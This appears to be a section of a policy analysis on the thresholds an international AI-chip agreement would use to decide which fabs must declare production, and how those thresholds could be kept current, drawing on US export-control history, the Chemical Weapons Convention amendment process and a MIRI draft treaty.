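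The World Semiconductor Council (2026), which brings together industry associations from China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States, welcomed governments' acknowledgement that no single region can replicate the whole supply chain. Its members also noted "some limit to fab substitutability". A rule that applies only to a complete national supply chain would therefore miss the usual arrangement, in which chip production depends on several regions.

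An any-one rule catches more because a cheat has to get past every check. If inspectors have a 70% chance of noticing missing parts at each stage, and the checks are independent, their chance of noticing at least one loss is:

1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 97%

The assumption of independence may not hold, because a government that controls all three stages can make the false reports match. The chance of detection might then be little better than 70%. If the stages are in three countries, three governments would have to conspire. Spreading production across borders therefore helps inspectors under an any-one rule but defeats them under an all-together rule.

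The any-one rule also covers SRAM chips, but it makes the list longer. If there are 30 HBM and packaging plants, inspecting them at the standard level would add 3,900 inspector-days a year, whatever threshold the agreement sets for logic.

Countries that have all the stages still deserve more attention. Similarly, where a state has accepted inspections of all its nuclear material, the IAEA maps each plausible series of steps to getting material for a weapon, taking into account the nuclear plants and skills the state already has. For chips, any one stage could trigger the duty to declare, and countries with fewer stages left to carry out in secret could get more visits. A country with only a packaging plant would need smuggled logic and HBM, so it would get fewer visits than one that also makes logic and HBM.

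### Fabs or hidden data centers

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse in monitored data centers, keeping new chips from leaving the system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They ask which task fails first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

Most controls on new chips don't depend on that amount, they argue, because inspectors follow each chip from the fab to a monitored data center. Fab controls, such as halting production wherever inspectors can't track it, are the exception. A secret fab for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible because it would be too large and complex. As the necessary amount falls, a simpler secret fab would be enough. But even a simple fab is bigger and easier to find than the data center that would use its chips, so the search for hidden data centers fails first.

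If hidden data centers are the weak point, inspectors should perhaps spend their time on them instead of on fabs that make car chips. That could favor a strict line, such as 5 nm. The number of existing chips supports this view. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think about a million may remain unaccounted for. An undeclared 7 nm fab making 1,000 wafers a month would need more than four years to produce the equivalent of a million H100s.

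Their argument, however, is about fabs that would have to be built in secret. A strict line exempts some fabs from the agreement, so those fabs need no secrecy. By the estimates above, a line at 5 nm would exempt 200,000 wafers a month of 7 nm-class capacity, including SMIC's. If a state used 43 of those wafers to make AI chips, there would be no secret building for satellites to find. The fab controls in *How to Catch a GPU* would then fail long before the necessary computing power had fallen far enough to make a secret fab practical.

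Scher and Thiergart judge that a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to create, and that regulations and whistleblower protections might be enough to detect one. Baker lists other ways to find a secret fab, including satellites, the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. He also warns against relying on an inspectorate's own searches. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, it did so mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. These methods work better if inspectors have a complete list of legitimate fabs, because they can then treat any other fab as suspicious.

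The difficulty of finding hidden data centers is a reason to set a broad threshold for declaring chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can leave the system, inspectors only have to find hidden clusters once, when the agreement begins. If exempt fabs keep supplying chips outside the system, inspectors have to repeat the search indefinitely. Satellites are of little use for finding a cluster of 758 H100-equivalents, so production records would then be among the few remaining sources of evidence.

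The best argument for a strict threshold, which puts fewer fabs on the list, is political. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they say may become the main constraint before technical problems do. Each extra fab on the list has an owner with trade secrets and a host government that may have little interest in AI. A list of 12 sites would be much easier to negotiate than one of 50.

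But under the tiers described earlier, the additional fabs would have only light duties. Moving the threshold from 16/14 nm to 28 nm would add about 25 sites. One annual visit of 10 inspector-days to each would take 250 inspector-days, the work of two or three inspectors.

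## Keeping thresholds current

The numbers proposed so far fit the chip industry of 2026, but an agreement might have to last for decades. Over that time, a threshold can become too broad if ordinary products improve until they cross it, or too narrow if people learn to do something dangerous without crossing it.

US export controls on computers covered too much. For years the government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One limit was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). That is about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985. Most new desktop computers in 2004 could do 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

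Limits on AI training tend to catch too little. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. If so, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. The warning sign that BIS gave foundries, a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, also caught too little, as BIS had concluded by January 2025 that chips with fewer transistors could reach its performance limits.

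The two problems can occur together, and no single threshold can solve both because they call for opposite corrections. Suppose the declaration threshold for logic fabs is 16/14 nm. As makers of car chips move from 28 nm to 16 nm, more of their fabs must be declared, and the owners ask for a looser threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms make a wafer from an exempt 28 nm fab more useful to a hidden AI project, which is a reason for a stricter threshold.

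A declaration threshold that covers too much capacity creates little more than extra paperwork, so negotiators can leave it too strict for longer than they could a cap on production.

### Raising a limit on fixed dates

The US foundry rule of January 2025 sets a transistor limit that rises on a schedule. A foundry or packager can clear a chip by stating its transistor count, and the initial limit is 30 billion. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The explanation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives no figure for 2028. Read literally, the limit would return to 30 billion that year, which BIS can hardly have intended.

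This works out to about 7.5% a year from 2025 to 2029. The transistor count of Nvidia's largest dies grew about four times as fast, from 21.1 billion in the V100 to 80 billion in the H100 five years later.

BIS left the limit for chips with HBM at 30 billion transistors. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict between the two corrections, because it gives ordinary processors room to grow while keeping the limit fixed for the chips most likely to be for AI. But it fails for AI chips that rely on SRAM. From 2029, a chip with just under 40 billion transistors would fall under the transistor limit for chips without HBM. If it had as much TPP per transistor as Groq's first processor, its TPP would be about 8,900, well over the 4,800 at which BIS restricts data-center chips.

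Chip designers plan years ahead, so a published schedule of threshold increases is useful to them. But the schedule is based on a forecast, and the thresholds will keep rising even if that forecast is wrong.

### Tying a limit to a product

A relative limit moves with the best or the typical product on the market. The closest example in computer controls comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. In December 2005 its 40 members based a limit for computer software and technology on the chips that manufacturers expected to be producing by the end of 2007. One of these, a dual-core Itanium, would have scored 0.0384 on the new scale, and the members set the limit at 0.04. The limit was still a fixed number, so it would go out of date once chips exceeded the projection.

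Thresholds can also be tied to one another. Under a US rule in the Federal Register (1994), the levels for exports to certain countries under special licenses depended on two other thresholds, so they rose when the government raised those. A 1996 rule used a fixed number instead. It required a special review of license applications for certain computers but exempted machines of 500 MTOPS or less. The basic control level was then 260 MTOPS, so the exemption covered machines between 260 and 500. When the government raised the basic level to 2,000 in 1998, the exemption no longer covered any machines. The government raised the basic level several more times, and BIS admitted in 2006 that the 500 MTOPS figure had been "repeatedly overlooked".

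A newer relative limit applies to volume. Since January 2026, companies applying to sell chips of the H200's class or below to China must certify that the total TPP sent there is less than half of what US customers received (Mondaq, 2026). The ceiling doubles if American purchases double, so the rule protects the American lead but sets no fixed limit on what China can buy.

In an agreement on chip plants, by contrast, the threshold should stay fixed or tighten over time, but one tied to the world's best process would loosen as that process improved. Suppose the agreement covered only fabs with at least half the transistor density of the best process. TSMC's 7 nm process, at 91 million transistors per mm², would no longer be covered once the best process passed 182 million. Yet a 7 nm wafer would provide as much computing power as before, and better algorithms would make that computing power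 more dangerous.

Tying a limit to a typical product makes more sense for exemptions. For example, the annex could require fabs to explain any design with a die more than twice the size of the largest phone processor sold in the previous year, instead of using a fixed limit of 300 mm². Inspectors could check the limit by buying phones and measuring their processors.

### Letting experts revise it

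The MTOPS limit has the longest record of repeated revision. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, traces its history. The table shows the level above which exports needed a license. From 1996, the figures are for a group of countries that included China and Russia.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
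| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year. The usual argument for raising it was that foreign companies sold similar machines, so the limit only hurt American exporters. Critics in Congress replied that the government explained too little about what each increase meant for national security. In 2000 GAO, Congress's auditing office, reviewed the controls and the president's justification for raising the limit to 28,000.

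A 1997 law had already slowed the process by making the president wait six months after sending Congress a written justification before a higher notification level took effect. Computer performance that doubles every year rises about 40% in six months. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days. International agreement also took time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the US raised its general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2003, a year after the Wassenaar members had revised theirs.

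The limit caught ordinary computers but missed powerful clusters, which a buyer could build by linking several machines that were each below the limit. A U.S. House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. Every increase in the limit made it easier.

The computer export controls needed a better measure than MTOPS. As early as 1995, a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark and argued that the limits should reflect both which machines mattered for military work and which technologies nobody could control any longer. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but he had to keep them because Congress had written them into law. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

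BIS replaced MTOPS in April 2006, more than ten years after the study. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which could double a cheap processor's score, and it treated ordinary processors much like the vector processors in specialized supercomputers. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at an unweighted speed of 0.83 trillion and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. This let BIS loosen the rule for ordinary computers while keeping it tight for the vector machines that worried it.

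The revision also kept some useless limits. To convert several older limits, BIS found a chip that scored at the limit under the old formula, calculated its score under the new one and rounded up. The limit of 6 MTOPS became 0.00001, so the rules still had a limit based on the Intel 386.

A government can also keep a technical threshold and change the rules for chips above it. The January 2026 rule did this for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, whose TPP, the same as the H100's, is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS used to presume that it would deny licenses to sell these chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case, and an independent laboratory must test the chips' performance before export. The change was more political than technical, since, according to Mondaq, the rule largely formalized what the Trump administration had announced on social media in December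 2025.

The tariff that followed a day later shows how a threshold can be too specific to last. One of its two categories covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second. This includes the H200 but not the H100, which has slower memory. A designer could take a chip out of the category by slightly changing its memory bandwidth.

### Amending a treaty

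Ordinary amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention are very hard to pass, because a majority of all member states must vote for them at a special conference, with none against, and every state that voted for them must then ratify them. Article XV provides a simpler route for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and requires that route for any change to the lists of chemicals. The tonnage thresholds for declaring plants are in the Verification Annex, so states could revise them this way if they agreed that the change was technical.

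1. A state sends its proposal to the director-general of the OPCW, who has 60 days to assess the consequences.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If a state objects, the conference of all member states decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the members, unless they choose another period.

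If everyone used all the time allowed and nobody objected, this would take about a year. An objection adds time, but the conference can still approve the proposal by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

The lists didn't change between 1997 and 2020. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how the first change came about. People had claimed in print for years that Soviet scientists had worked on novichoks, nerve agents more toxic than those on the lists. States took up the question only after someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a novichok in England in March 2018.

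The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change on October 16, 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021). Russia objected at first but, according to Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, agreed after other states accepted its own proposal to add different chemicals. The conference adopted the changes on November 27, 2019, and they took effect on June 7, 2020 (OPCW, 2020), 600 days after the proposal. The change did not take effect in Canada, one of the proposers, until February 2021.

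Kelle warns that a list can never fully express a general ban. The Convention prohibits any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list, so using a novichok was already illegal in 2018. The gap affected declarations and routine inspections. An agreement on chips could use the same structure. Plants that met the thresholds in its annex would have to declare automatically, and the general duty on plants "producing or potentially producing" AI chips would still cover a plant that had found a way to stay below the thresholds.

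### What the MIRI draft allows

Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses that would need more study. They also suggest that such details might belong outside the agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, each country settles its inspection arrangements with the IAEA separately.

Article III lets the inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, propose changes to technical definitions, including those needed for chip production under Article VI. Each member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto the Body's decisions. The Council's decisions need consensus, and without it "the proposed changes are not adopted". The article doesn't make clear whether a proposal takes effect when neither member vetoes it or only when both approve. The difference could be large if a member is reluctant, because staying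 silent is politically easier than voting for a change.

The draft also has an emergency procedure that lets the director-general immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. This list doesn't include definitions for chip production. Emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

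An emergency power over production definitions would be worth having, preferably for about six months, which covers the time from wafer to chip. There is some reason to leave production out, because someone can start a prohibited training run in an afternoon, while about 16 weeks pass between a finished logic die and a shipped chip. An emergency definition that lasted thirty days would expire long before the first chip came out. But even a short declaration duty is useful, because a fab that has reported its processes and admitted inspectors can't take the information back.

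Negotiators could also link the thresholds to each other, as the 1994 export rule did. The lowest quantities in the tiers proposed earlier for chip plants come from the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster. If the annex expressed those quantities as multiples of that limit, an emergency cut from 16 to 8 would halve them too. The manufacturing process test would not change.

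### Ten years with three lines

A rough example using transistor density, which is easier to change by a percentage than a pitch limit, shows how three different thresholds would age. Nvidia's V100, made at 12 nm, has about 26 million transistors per mm², the A100 (7 nm) has 66 million and the H100 (5 nm class) has 98 million. A similar chip at 28 nm would have about 13 million. All three thresholds start at 25 million, which covers 16/14 nm fabs and everything denser.

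- The fixed line stays at 25 million.
- The rising line goes up by 7.5% a year, the rate in the US foundry rule, and reaches 52 million after ten years.
- The tightening line can only go down. Here it falls at the same rate, to 12 million.

The example starts with the rough site counts used earlier: 12 sites at 5 nm and below, 4 more at 7 nm, 9 at 16/14 nm and 25 at 28 nm. It assumes that each year one new site opens at 5 nm or below and one 28 nm site moves to 16/14 nm. Both rates are guesses.

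The example measures the danger below the threshold by a hidden training run that now needs 325 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The computing needed for the same result has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. That would probably slow under an agreement that restricts AI research, so the example assumes a factor of 1.3. The wafer counts are for the densest process that each threshold exempts, with modern chip designs and no yield losses. A wafer carries 14 H100-equivalents at 16/14 nm, 7 at 28 nm and perhaps 3.5 at 40 nm.

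| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents needed for the hidden run | 325 | 88 | 24 |
| Fixed line: declared sites | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Fixed line: exempt wafers needed | 47 | 13 | 4 |
| Rising line: declared sites | 25 | 21 | 26 |
| Rising line: exempt wafers needed | 47 | 7 | 2 |
| Tightening line: declared sites | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Tightening line: exempt wafers needed | 47 | 13 | 7 |

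The rising line keeps the list short, but it permanently drops the 16/14 nm fabs in its first year. By year 10 it leaves out 19 sites that the fixed line includes. Visiting each of them once a year would take about two inspectors. Saving two inspectors' work is a poor reason to lose track of fabs that could each make the hidden cluster's chips from two wafers.

The fixed and tightening lines cover the same sites until the tenth year, when the tightening line reaches the 28 nm fabs and adds 15 sites. The last row also shows that no line can do much on its own. Even under the strictest line, a state needs only seven exempt wafers after ten years, because the algorithms improve by a factor of almost 14 while the strictest and loosest lines differ by a factor of four.

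If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the example would break down much sooner. After five years the same run would need 1.3 H100-equivalents, or about four RTX 4090 gaming cards. No rule about factories could prevent that, which supports the claim by Scher and colleagues that limits on chips can't last without limits on research.

### Three shocks

Progress won't be this smooth. Suppose a Chinese company starts selling a working EUV scanner in year 3. All three lines would still cover the fabs that use it, because nobody would buy such a machine to make chips at 16 nm density. But the notice duty applies to fabs with immersion scanners, so a new fab that combined Chinese EUV scanners with older dry ones could avoid it. Negotiators could prevent this by defining scanners by what they can do, for example "any scanner that prints a pitch below 80 nm in one exposure", which covers immersion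 and EUV scanners but not dry ones.

A shift to accelerators without HBM would do more harm. If most new AI chips used SRAM instead of HBM, tracking HBM and packaging would no longer make up for a line at 16/14 nm. Negotiators would have to move the line to 28 nm, which would add 20 sites in year 5. The rising line would instead exempt 14 nm fabs like the one that made Groq's chip. The annex could prepare for this by moving the line to 28 nm automatically if chips without HBM exceeded, say, 10% of the computing capacity that plants reported in a year.

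The most dangerous shock is a sudden advance in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a similar advance arrived in year 5 of the example, the hidden run would need 12 H100-equivalents instead of 88. That is below the draft's limit of 16, so anyone could do the run on a cluster the agreement leaves unmonitored. The emergency procedure suits this case because the director-general could cut the cluster limit the same day. A similar cut to the limits for fabs would not help, because the chips would already be in use.

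Such an advance might come with little warning. The draft's monitoring of medium-sized training runs could give some warning, because inspectors would see whether models trained with the same amount of computing were getting better.

### Who gains from deadlock

Fast procedures are less predictable. BIS can act quickly because it needs nobody's agreement, as when it rewrote its DRAM limits after six weeks. The Wassenaar members' new computer formula took about a year to go from a proposal in April 2005 to US law, and the change to the chemical lists took 600 days. A company spending billions of dollars on a fab would like its rules to stay the same for years. That is a strong argument for slower procedures when the rule caps output, but a much weaker one when it requires reporting, since a fab owner can fill in a new form within weeks.

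A schedule continues even if the parties disagree. Under the Convention, an objection sends the proposal to a vote. Under the MIRI draft, the old number stays, which favors whichever Council member prefers it. If a threshold of 16/14 nm covers too little production, the member with more fabs at 28 nm gains from blocking a stricter one. It could also ask for something in return for its consent, as Russia did over the chemical lists.

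When a threshold is too broad, deadlock over changing it mostly hurts countries without a vote. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most AI chips, would have no seat on the draft's Council at first. The Council could invite other parties to join its debates, but not to vote.

Negotiators could reverse the default by writing into the annex that the line moves from 16/14 nm to 28 nm after five years unless both Council members agree to keep it. A member that wanted the looser line would then need the other's agreement, and refusing to talk would leave it with the stricter one. Emergency definitions for declarations could also remain in force until both members agreed to cancel them. That would give the director-general a lot of power, and a member that felt unfairly treated couldn't dismiss the director-general alone, because dismissal also needs Council consensus. Governments might accept this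 for a reporting duty, where a bad decision means some extra forms and visits, but they would be very unlikely to accept it for a limit on how many chips their companies can make.
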